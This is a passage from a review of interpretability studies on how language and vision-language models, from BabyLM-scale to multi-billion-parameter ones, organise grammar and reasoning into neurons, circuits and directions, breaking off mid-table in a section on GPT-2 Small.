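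But the presence of a picture may affect the decoder regardless of what the picture shows. GIT's training data paired pictures only with captions, never with speech or stories. A picture therefore always indicated that the text was a caption, and removing it shifts the decoder toward predicting dialogue or prose. Some of the neurons that differ between the two VQA lists may simply be those used for one kind of text or the other. Researchers could check this by pairing each question with a photograph from a different question, which would keep a picture present but remove the relevant information.

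In Flamingo, unlike in GIT, the lists of top neurons for VQA with and without pictures had many neurons in common. Klerings and colleagues suggest that pictures support Flamingo's text decoder but redirect GIT's. Seeing the picture raised Flamingo's score by 7.3 points and GIT's by 4.0, so a model can evidently make good use of pictures without switching to a different set of top neurons.

The researchers attribute the exception to Flamingo's training. They say the text and image parts first learn separately, then stay frozen while the cross-attention layers that connect them are trained, so the text decoder would keep the neurons it had already developed for text. This describes the original, much larger Flamingo, but it doesn't seem to fit the BabyLM version, which has only enough frozen parameters for the image encoder. The text decoder must therefore have continued learning. Charpentier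 and colleagues also mention only a frozen image encoder when they describe the baselines released in 2025.

The way each model takes in images may be a better explanation. Ganescu and colleagues describe how GIT places image vectors in the same sequence as the text, so attention is divided between images and words from the first layer onwards. In each of Flamingo's cross-attention layers, a learned number controls how much image information gets through. If these numbers are small, the model processes text in nearly the same way with an image as without one. Reading the numbers from the trained model would test this, but nobody appears to have reported them.

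### Removing the VQA neurons

Klerings and colleagues tested the VQA neurons directly by mean-ablating, for each subtask, either the top 100 neurons from the run with pictures or the top 100 from the run without. In both cases they measured how well the model answered that subtask's questions with the pictures present. An answer counted as correct if its logit was higher than that of a single wrong answer, so guessing would score 50 per cent rather than 12.5.

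Removing 100 neurons, less than 0.3 per cent of those in a 12-layer decoder, lowered GIT's accuracy on eight of the ten subtasks. This confirms that attribution patching found neurons with some influence on the answers. On some subtasks, removing the list from the run with pictures hurt accuracy about as much as removing the text-only list. On others, removing the list from the run with pictures hurt more, which the researchers read as a possible sign that the model had successfully combined pictures and text. On still others, removing the text-only list hurt more, and there the model probably relied mainly on which answers usually go with which questions.

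Accuracy rose on the remaining two subtasks, identifying colours and counting. GIT had been comparatively bad at both. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the top neurons may have carried misleading information, or that removing them led the model to use a different shortcut that happened to work better. Chance is also a plausible explanation for counting, where each of the 27 questions is worth 3.7 points of accuracy. It is less likely for colours, which had 2,343 questions.

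In Flamingo, the ablation lowered accuracy only slightly, on seven of the ten subtasks. The effect may be small because more than 100 neurons contribute to each task, or because the important processing happens in the cross-attention layers, which the ablation left intact.

If GIT had separate mechanisms for questions with and without pictures, these ablations should produce the following double dissociation.

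| Neurons removed | Accuracy with pictures | Accuracy without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 from runs with pictures | Should fall, and did on most subtasks | Should hold up, not reported |
| Top 100 from runs without pictures | Should hold up, but fell on several subtasks | Should fall, not reported |

The experiment provides results for only one column of this table, and half of them contradict the prediction. The neurons that matter most without images still matter when images are present, and on some subtasks they matter more than the neurons identified with images. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions may share more relevant neurons than the top-100 lists show, or that the neurons on the two lists may redundantly encode similar mechanisms. Either possibility weakens the case for distinct mechanisms.

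The text-only neurons could also be general-purpose, so that removing them would harm almost any task. The study reports no control in which random neurons were removed, and it tested each subtask only with that subtask's own neurons removed. Where two VQA subtasks share over 70 of their top 100 neurons, removing the neurons for one would probably harm performance on the other too. That would suggest a module for VQA as a whole, or for its question format, rather than for colours or locations in particular.

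The researchers could have checked for a full double dissociation with tests they already had, because GIT scores well above chance on VQA and somewhat above chance on grammar. Removing the VQA neurons and testing grammar, then removing the grammar neurons and testing VQA, would show whether the two tasks depend on different neurons.

### The same task as a picture and as text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, avoided the problem of an impossible text-only task by writing five tasks in two forms that contain the same information. In the counting task, for example, the model is given either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of those objects, with the same question about how many there are. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. The researchers tested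 three models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters and checked that each performed well above chance on both forms.

They scored attention heads and single MLP neurons with attribution patching and integrated gradients, then took the smallest circuit for each form of a task that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They counted the same component at different positions in the prompt as different components, which let them compare the circuits in three stages. The overlap figures below are Jaccard indices, rescaled so that random circuits of the same sizes score zero.

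| Part of the prompt | Overlap between picture and text circuits | Performance after exchanging that part |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or its description | Near zero | No better than with random components |
| The question | 12% | Almost unchanged |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 38% | Almost unchanged |

The circuits overlapped by only 18 per cent on average, although the question was the same in both forms. If two lists of equal size had a Jaccard index of 12 per cent, they would share about 21 of every 100 components. Larger models that can handle both forms therefore also use largely different components for pictures and text. This makes the low overlap in GIT's VQA lists more believable, despite the problems with the other two tests.

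The exchange experiment shows that different components can do the same thing. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the text circuit's components at the question with those from the picture circuit, the text circuit still worked. The reverse exchange also worked, as did exchanging the components at the answer. Only the components that processed the picture or its description were not interchangeable. A further intervention pointed to the same stage. Activations at the picture's positions come to resemble those for the equivalent text only in later layers. Copying these later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on the picture tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the accuracy gap between the picture and text forms of the tasks.

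Klerings and colleagues report one list of neurons per subtask and don't break it down by input position, so their results can't separate differences in how GIT processes the picture from differences in how it processes the question. Their phrase "distinct mechanisms" implies that GIT processes the question differently. In the larger models, the components at the question positions were mostly different but functionally equivalent. An exchange experiment on GIT's VQA neurons could show whether the same is true at child scale.

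### Merging and gating in BabyLM models

Two BabyLM projects from 2025 tried to manage how images and text interact in small models. Neither looked for task neurons, but their results are relevant to whether image and text processing can be separated.

Such work starts from a disappointment. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) notes that earlier research had found no clear evidence that images help a model learn language from a human-sized amount of text, and they may even get in the way. In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil trained a text-only model and an image-and-text model from the same initial weights. The text-only model reached 74.8 per cent on BLiMP and the other 73.8. They then blended the two models, weight by weight:

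merged weights = *α* · text-only weights + (1 − *α*) · image-and-text weights

With *α* at 0.3, the merged model kept up its grammar score late in training, when the image-and-text model's score began to drop, without a significant fall in Winoground accuracy. The blend changes every neuron by the same proportion, so its success doesn't show that grammar and vision use different neurons. Because the two models start from the same weights, a researcher could test this by copying only the top grammar neurons from the text-only model into the image-and-text model. If grammar improved and the picture scores stayed the same, that would show that the grammar neurons can be separated from those used for vision.

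Ganescu and colleagues built the separation into the model with a gate, a set of learned numbers *g* between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of each word's vector:

mixed vector = *g* · text vector + (1 − *g*) · vector with image information

The gate gave the picture more weight for nouns and verbs, and more for concrete words than for abstract ones. Its average value, which was lower when the picture had more weight, was 0.34 for very concrete words and 0.43 for very abstract ones, although the correlation with concreteness was weak, at −0.14. An otherwise identical model without the gate performed about as well, even though this way of using the picture seems sensible. It scored 74.7 per cent on BLiMP against 74.3 with the gate, 51.3 against 51.6 on Winoground, and 50.6 against 50.0 on VQA.

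## How grammatical mechanisms form as training data grows

Klerings and colleagues examined a network at the end of training, when most kinds of grammar item had largely separate top neurons. Their results can't show whether more text would have merged those neurons. Other researchers have followed individual grammatical mechanisms through training. In one BabyLM model, two related constructions came to share part of a mechanism within 100 million words. In the larger Pythia models, the neurons behind subject-verb agreement kept changing long after the models had learned to choose the right verb form.

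### Questions and topicalization

In "Who did the teacher like?", the verb has no object after it because "who" fills that role. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Topicalization, as in "The author, the teacher liked", also has a filler and a gap, and many linguistic theories attribute both constructions to one underlying rule. Children hear such questions very often but almost never hear topicalization. A learner with a shared rule could apply what it had learned from questions to topicalization, while a learner that stored separate word patterns would have very few examples of topicalization to learn from.

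Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for a shared mechanism in a BabyLM model with the GPT-2 Small design, trained on a 100-million-word corpus. The model's developers saved a copy after every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. Desai and Nair give these amounts in tokens, but the intervals match the BabyLM schedule, which Choshen and colleagues define in words.

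Copies up to 100 million words were trained only on new text, and later copies were trained on the same corpus up to ten times. The 10-million-word copy is therefore not equivalent to a Strict-Small model, which may be trained on its 10 million words ten times.

### Distributed alignment search

A ranking of single neurons would miss a shared mechanism that occupies a direction in the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such directions. Desai and Nair used the simplest version, which finds one direction at a time:

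1. Take a base sentence with no filler, "Did the teacher like", which should continue with "him", and a source sentence with a filler, "Who did the teacher like", which should continue with a question mark.
2. Run the model on both, and record the vectors *h*(base) and *h*(source) at one layer and one position in the sentence.
3. Choose a direction **a** of length 1. Replace the part of *h*(base) that lies along **a** with the corresponding part of *h*(source), and leave everything else alone.
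4. Let the later layers compute from the altered vector, and measure how probable the question mark has become.
5. Adjust **a** to make the question mark more probable, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and repeat with more sentence pairs.

The replacement in the third step is

*h*(new) = *h*(base) + **a** · [**a**ᵀ(*h*(source) − *h*(base))]

The expression in square brackets is a single number, the difference between the two vectors along **a**. In an invented two-dimensional example, *h*(base) is (1, 2), *h*(source) is (6, 7) and **a** is (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the vectors is (5, 5), and its component along **a** is 7, so the new vector is (1, 2) + 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, 7.6). The new vector matches the source along **a** and the base in the direction perpendicular to **a**.

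Desai and Nair trained a separate direction for each of 12 layers and 6 positions, using 2,000 sentence pairs each time. They scored a direction by how far it moved the odds between the two continuations:

score = log [*P*(source answer) / *P*(base answer)] after − the same quantity before

If "him" is four times as probable as the question mark before the intervention and a quarter as probable after it, the odds change by a factor of 16 and the score is 2.8. The researchers kept the best score from any layer at each position.

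Researchers tested whether two constructions share a mechanism by training a direction on one and applying it to the other. For example, a direction learned from questions might also make the model predict the end of the sentence after "Actually, the teacher liked", which needs an object. The transfer score should be near zero if the mechanisms are unrelated, and about as high as the score within one construction if they are the same.

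### Partial sharing within 100 million words

| Direction learned from | Tested on | Score after 100 million words | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 | about 39,000 times |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 | about 18,000 times |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 | about 2,500 times |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 | about 500 times |

A direction fitted to one construction changes the odds 500-fold in the other, which is a substantial effect but much weaker than the effect within either construction. Desai and Nair describe the mechanisms as shared but sensitive to the construction. Elsewhere they write that what the model learns about one construction does not generalise to others, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

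The scores grew steadily with training, from around 0.8 after a million words to around 3 after 10 million, and began to exceed 8 at around 50 million. The advantage of testing within a construction averaged 1.33 over all 19 copies of the model up to 100 million words. It was 3.2 in the last copy, so the two constructions did not simply merge with more training.

After the first 100 million words, the model was trained only on repeated text. The mechanisms continued to strengthen until about 500 to 700 million words, but transfer between the constructions levelled off soon after the new text ran out. Sharing between constructions may depend on new examples. But learning also slows late in most training runs, and a single run can't separate the two explanations.

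Desai and Nair expected questions, which are common, to help with topicalization, which is rare, but transfer was stronger in the other direction. They suggest that the model processes questions in a more specialised way because it sees so many. A simpler explanation is that the topicalized sentences were more varied. They differed in both the opening adverb and the filler, with about 1.9 million possible pairs, whereas the questions always began with "who" or "what" and allowed about 21,000. A direction learned from more varied sentences should generalise better regardless of how the model processes them. It's also unclear whether the asymmetry lasts, because it disappears in later copies of the model according to the paper's text but persists according to a figure caption.

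The contrast between a pronoun and a punctuation mark is a further complication, because a direction that encoded only that the sentence can end would transfer between the constructions without representing a filler. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested for this in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. In their control, the answer was again a full stop or a pronoun, but it depended on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not. Transfer across seven filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to the control. Desai and Nair, who modelled their experiment on this one, acknowledge that punctuation might affect the result but do not report such a control for the BabyLM model.

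Desai and Nair also argue that children must have biases specific to language, because infants show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, well before they have heard 50 million words. The slow learning of one text-only network can't establish this, since a different general-purpose learner might be faster.

### Shared directions and shared components

A model can use different attention heads or MLP blocks to produce the same direction in its activations for two constructions. DAS intervenes on the residual stream, so it doesn't show which of these components put the information there. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual components in Pythia and Gemma models. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three attention heads carried information about the filler in all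 seven constructions.

Words such as "any" and "ever" need a suitable context, so "no student has any" is fine and "the student has any" is not. Negation, questions and superlatives can all supply that context, but Kumon and Yanaka found that different components of the model mattered for different ones. A larger model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens can thus have a shared mechanism for one grammatical family and several for another.

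Their study also gives a reason to distrust low transfer scores from DAS. When they tested the learned directions on unfamiliar words and sentence templates, the scores fell sharply, while activation patching, which involves no training, gave nearly the same results. Some of the gap between questions and topicalization in the BabyLM model could therefore come from directions that overfit their training sentences.

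Frequency affected how soon Pythia used the shared mechanism for each construction. For embedded questions ("The man knows who the teacher liked"), patching scores in the residual stream were close to their final values by step 4,000 of training. For pseudo-clefts ("Who the teacher liked was…"), which are about a fifteenth as common, the scores were still below their final values at step 10,000. If this also holds for child-scale models, their training may end while rarer constructions are only partly connected to a shared mechanism.

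### Constructions that models learn at different rates

Rozner and colleagues tested a wider range of grammar in eight BabyLM models, four limited to 10 million words of training data and four to 100 million. The models fill in missing words, so the researchers could hide one word of a construction and measure the probability the model gave to that word. For example, in "He has not been put on trial, let alone found guilty", a model that has learned the construction should give "alone" a probability close to 1.

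| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa large, about 30 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let alone" (average of both words) | 49 | 94 | 99 |
| "much less" in the same sense | 4 | 57 | 96 |
| Nouns in the pattern "day upon day" | 18 | 81 | 94 |
| Comparative words in "the more, the merrier" | 96 | 100 | 100 |

The scores are percentages. For the "day upon day" pattern, Rozner and colleagues counted only phrases that never occurred in the 100-million-word GPT-BERT's training text, so this model must have learned a general pattern that it could apply to new nouns.

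"Let alone" and "much less" mean almost the same thing and occur in the same kind of sentence, but GPT-BERT learned them at very different rates. Its 100-million-word corpus contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the uses of "much less" have the relevant sense. The rest are ordinary comparisons such as "worked much less". A model that treated the two phrases as variants of one construction might have needed fewer examples of "much less". The difference in rates is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because even with a shared mechanism the model would have to learn which fixed words the construction allows. Rozner and colleagues hid input words and measured output probabilities, so their results don't show what happened inside the network.

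The amount of training data explains only part of these results. GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words, did better on "let alone" than LTG-BERT, another entrant's model, which was trained on 100 million words and averaged 41 per cent. Differences in design and training can matter as much as a tenfold difference in text, so findings about how one BabyLM model organises its grammar may not apply to another with the same data budget.

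### An agreement circuit that shrinks

Yao and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a grammatical mechanism changes during training. They studied checkpoints saved at intervals during the training of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and of ten Pythia-410m models with different random seeds. The prompts had the form "The keys to the cabinet", and a model passed an item only if it gave "are" a higher probability than "is" when the subject was "keys", and the reverse when it was "key".

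The models learned subject-verb agreement quickly. At step 512 they preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and each passed less than 2 per cent of the items. By step 2,000, the median score of the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent, and the larger model scored 99.0 per cent. Both figures were a few points lower when training ended at step 143,000.

The neurons changed much more than the scores. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject noun and estimated how many it took to reach 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so multiplying by the number of steps gives the amount of training text.

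| Step | Tokens read | Neurons, Pythia-1b | Neurons, Pythia-410m, median of ten seeds (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 555 | 473 (345–766) |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 83 | 154 (68–357) |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | 42 | 51 (29–349) |
| 18,000 | 38 billion | 21 | 20 (14–178) |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 41 | 16 (9–58) |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 31 | 22 (6–255) |

Grammatical mechanisms initially involved a few hundred neurons, but within about an eighth of the training run, a few dozen or fewer were usually enough. These neurons mostly came from the original group. In Pythia-1b, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The set sizes are estimates, because the researchers tested sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them.

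Unlike the other eight, two of the ten seeds had sudden setbacks late in training, and the number of neurons jumped at the same time. In one of them, agreement remained accurate throughout, yet none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were in its final set of 30. A model can evidently replace the neurons it uses for a task without any lasting change in performance.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb also changed. In Pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer carried most of this information at step 2,000. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. The most important head changed in six of the ten smaller models, and the three most important heads changed in all ten. Neurons that had worked with the old head in Pythia-1b gradually began working with the new one.

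Yao and colleagues reduced the main route in the fully trained Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject noun respond strongly to plurals. The head moves this information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb, some of them towards the wrong one. Mean-ablating this circuit removed 78 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb. Mean-ablating the head and all of the roughly 115,000 MLP neurons on the same route removed 83 per cent. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, where ablating it removed 73 per cent of the preference.

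The 18 neurons are only part of the model's machinery for agreement. The researchers chose some of the candidates by hand, and they left out the first layer's MLP block because ablating it damages the model's predictions generally. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. Still, the circuit is small, and the researchers found with DAS, consistent with this, that a single direction in the first head's output accounted for nearly all its effect on agreement.

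### Repeated text and new text

It is hard to judge whether a BabyLM model reaches the sparse stage, because most of the text it is trained on is repeated. At 1.3 tokens per word, the amounts of training text compare as follows.

| Model | Different text | Total read, with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM Strict-Small, ten passes | 13 million tokens | 130 million tokens |
| BabyLM Strict, ten passes | 130 million | 1.3 billion |
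| GIT, up to 30 passes | 130 million | up to 3.9 billion |
| Pythia at step 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Pythia at step 18,000 | 38 billion | 38 billion |

A Strict model's total exposure, including repeated text, matches Pythia's at about step 620, when Pythia had barely begun to learn agreement. GIT's total exposure could come close to Pythia's at step 2,000, when Pythia handled agreement accurately but the circuit was still diffuse. By step 2,000, though, Pythia had read 32 times as much unique text as either model.

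Some BabyLM models handle agreement quite well, which none could do if the amount of text alone decided how far a model gets. The number of times a model updates its weights also matters. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that, with a fixed amount of text, larger batches can mean fewer updates. Pythia makes one update for every 2.1 million tokens, or about 620 over 1.3 billion tokens. A small model that read the same amount in batches of 16,384 tokens would make about 79,000 updates, more than half as many as Pythia makes in its entire run.

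Repeating the training data could help or hinder the formation of a compact circuit. A model that reads the same sentences repeatedly may memorise them and so be less likely to develop a compact general solution. However, Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later replaces that solution with a sparser, more general one. Researchers first described grokking in networks trained for a very long time on small datasets, so repetition doesn't necessarily prevent this change.

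No one appears to have published a count of agreement neurons in BabyLM models over the course of training. Researchers could make one, as Yao and colleagues did for Pythia, because the BabyLM rules require entrants to release copies of their models from throughout training.

Knowing how many neurons agreement depends on in GIT would help to interpret its neuron lists. Suppose two kinds of agreement depended on the same 470 neurons, about as many as agreement required in Pythia-410m at step 2,000, but the neurons' rankings for the two were unrelated. The two top-100 lists would share about 21 neurons (100²/470), which is close to the highest overlaps that Klerings and colleagues found between GIT's grammar subtasks. This calculation is only an illustration, because GIT has far fewer neurons than Pythia and shared neurons would probably rank somewhat similarly for related tasks. But if agreement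 in GIT is spread across many neurons, an overlap of 20 per cent could come from one large shared mechanism instead of two mostly separate ones.

### Groups of neurons that settle early

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had suggested that broad organisation comes before fine detail. The researchers trained two models and examined groups of neurons instead of circuits. The first model was a Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model whose groups are fixed in advance. The second was T5, an ordinary transformer. They divided each of T5's MLP layers into 16 groups by putting related neurons together, without changing the network.

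Each neuron's score measured how well its activation distinguished positive from negative examples of a function, such as telling apart two senses of a word or recognising a true fact. A group's score was the average over its neurons. In fully trained models, neurons that scored highly on the same kind of function tended to be in the same groups. Adding noise to the activations of about 3 per cent of T5's groups, chosen by their scores on several tasks, reduced the model's accuracy on those tasks to chance.

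Zhang and colleagues compared each saved copy of the model with the next to see when this organisation appeared. The ranking of groups had largely stopped changing after about 15 per cent of training, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive copies. The ranking of single neurons took until about 75 per cent to settle. Averages are steadier than individual scores, but random groups of the same size also settled later than the actual groups, so averaging can't explain the whole difference. The evidence for T5 is weaker because the researchers took its groups from the finished model and applied them to the earlier copies. The Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem, and its groups also settled early.

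This fits the Pythia results fairly well. By about step 21,000, 15 per cent of the way through Pythia's training, the agreement circuit had lost most of its neurons and Pythia-1b had switched to its final leading head. In both studies, much of the large-scale change happened early, and smaller adjustments continued afterwards.

However, the two studies measured different things. A group's ranking can stay the same while the number of neurons a task depends on falls from hundreds to dozens. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well activations predict a function, whereas Yao and colleagues measured how an intervention affected the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested no functions specific to syntax, and 15 per cent of a training run is a very different amount of text for a BabyLM model than for T5.

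### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

A network with a general mechanism for agreement should use some of the same units for subject-verb, determiner-noun and anaphor agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for such units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

For each of the 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP, the study identified the 1 per cent of units whose activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These units were individual entries in the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

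| Unit sets compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same type of sentence pair | 63–95% |
| Different types of determiner-noun agreement | 69% |
| Different types of subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Different types of anaphor agreement | 23% |
| One kind of agreement and another | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other grammar | 6–8% |
| Chance | 1% |

The three kinds of agreement share more units with one another than with the rest of grammar, and the researchers conclude that agreement is a real category for these models. But most of the units for one kind of agreement are not in the set for another. Unreliable measurement isn't the main reason, because the sets of units found from two halves of the same data overlap heavily.

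The overlap between kinds of agreement is about the same as the 20 per cent that Klerings and colleagues found in GIT for two pairs of grammar subtasks. The studies used different units, scores and cut-offs, so the match may be a coincidence. But the GIT result shows that an overlap of this size isn't unique to child-scale training.

A control experiment weakens the evidence that some units are specific to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped by 13 per cent with the agreement units. This is only slightly less than the overlap between some kinds of agreement, and more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected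 word.

The causal evidence is also limited. Setting the top units for a type of sentence pair to zero lowered accuracy on that type by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the effect ranged from 20.9 points in one model to 0.8 in another. The researchers did not test whether removing the units for subject-verb agreement affects anaphor agreement, and they describe their analysis as mainly correlational. Correlational analysis is common in this field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found that only 19 per cent used methods that intervene on the model.

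## Whether larger and more capable models are more modular

Child-scale models are fairly good at grammar but close to chance on questions about the world, so researchers can't use them to test whether language models separate language from reasoning. Larger models can do both. Han and colleagues tested six of them and found that tasks of the same kind shared about four times as many important neurons as tasks of different kinds. In GPT-2 Small, which fails at reasoning, only the language tasks grouped together. A model therefore seems to need some competence at a kind of task before its neurons for those tasks form a recognisable group. But among the six larger models, size made no difference to modularity, and researchers who used other methods found weaker divisions.

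### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In the human brain, largely separate networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues asked whether tasks that depend on the same brain network also depend on the same neurons in a language model. They used 46 tasks, each made of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers.

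| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" / "Some customers know this" | men / man |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 - 129 =" / "130 - 129 =" | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck dropped in a bath / an iron chain dropped in a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition / Ali lost the competition | joyful / sad |

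Six of the language tasks come from BLiMP, and three of the social tasks are adapted from EWoK. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and number puzzles. The researchers assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general, and many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner.

The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and all have had instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. A task counted for a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60 per cent of the pairs, where guessing gives 25 per cent. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

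### Overlap and ablation by domain

Han and colleagues tested the overlaps causally by ablating the top neurons for one task while the model did another. They used counterfactual ablation, taking the replacement values from the second task's prompts.

| Domain | Jaccard index within the domain | Jaccard index with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
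|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All task pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Language is the most clearly separated domain. Ablating the neurons for one language task did 44 times as much damage to other language tasks as to reasoning. Clustering the tasks by neuron overlap nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

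The averages in the last row depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make up 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the average same-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

The evidence for a social-reasoning module is much weaker. Social tasks shared significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks (*p* = 0.017), but the ablation results were not significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). Removing neurons for tasks in other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as removing neurons for other social tasks did.

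The neurons for the different domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, rather than in separate parts of the network. Only the language neurons are also common in the early layers.

### Longer lists and other ablations

The strength of the separation depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. The Jaccard figures in the table below are averages over the six models. The accuracy figures are for one of those models, Qwen2.5-32B, and weight the four domains equally.

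| Neurons kept | Jaccard within domains | Jaccard across domains | Ratio | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

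The difference between domains is significant in every row, but it becomes much smaller as the lists get longer. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists must overlap more by chance, but this accounts for little of the change. Two random lists, each containing 5 per cent of the neurons, would have a Jaccard index of 2.6 per cent, and subtracting that from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Moderately important neurons evidently serve several domains, and the specialised ones are mostly at the very top of each list.

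Changing the replacement value preserves the separation but makes the damage much smaller. Each cell below gives Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy loss on tasks in the same domain, then in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
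| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Counterfactual values remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. With mean ablation, the model lost only 1.8 points on physical reasoning. The model therefore keeps most of its ability at one physical task without the top neurons for another, and the headline loss of 25.9 points overstates how much the tasks in a domain depend on shared neurons.

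Counterfactual ablation can also make domains look more independent than they are. A neuron necessary for reading any subtraction problem might have the same activation on "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", so replacing one activation with the other would change nothing. Zero ablation doesn't have this weakness. Setting the language neurons to zero lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points, which is better evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on them.

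### Similar prompts within a domain

Tasks in the same domain also have similar prompts. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and three of the social tasks also include two solved examples. Attribution patching leaves out neurons that are equally active on both prompts in a pair, so shared wording isn't enough to produce an overlap. But a neuron that helps the model choose between the two answers shown in the examples could rank highly in all seven physical tasks even if it is unrelated to physics.

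Han and colleagues checked how well the prompts' text could reproduce the four domains. They measured similarity in four ways and ran the same clustering on each.

| Similarity measure | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Meaning of whole sentences (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average meaning of the words (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

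They also used regression to test whether two tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The tasks did under all four measures of similarity, by 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence measure and by 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't fully explain the grouping by domain, but the meaning of the prompts explains a good part of it. None of the four measures isolates the effect of a shared template. Comparing the physical and social tasks that include solved examples with those that don't would test that effect more directly.

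### GPT-2 Small groups only the language tasks

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the whole analysis on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that can't do most of the tasks, and kept all 46 tasks regardless of accuracy. If the prompts or the scoring method produced the four groups, those groups should appear in GPT-2 Small as well.

| Domain | Both prompts right, GPT-2 Small | Both prompts right, six large models |
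|---|---|---|
| Language | 77% | 83% |
| Formal reasoning | 3% | 85% |
| Physical reasoning | 5% | 81% |
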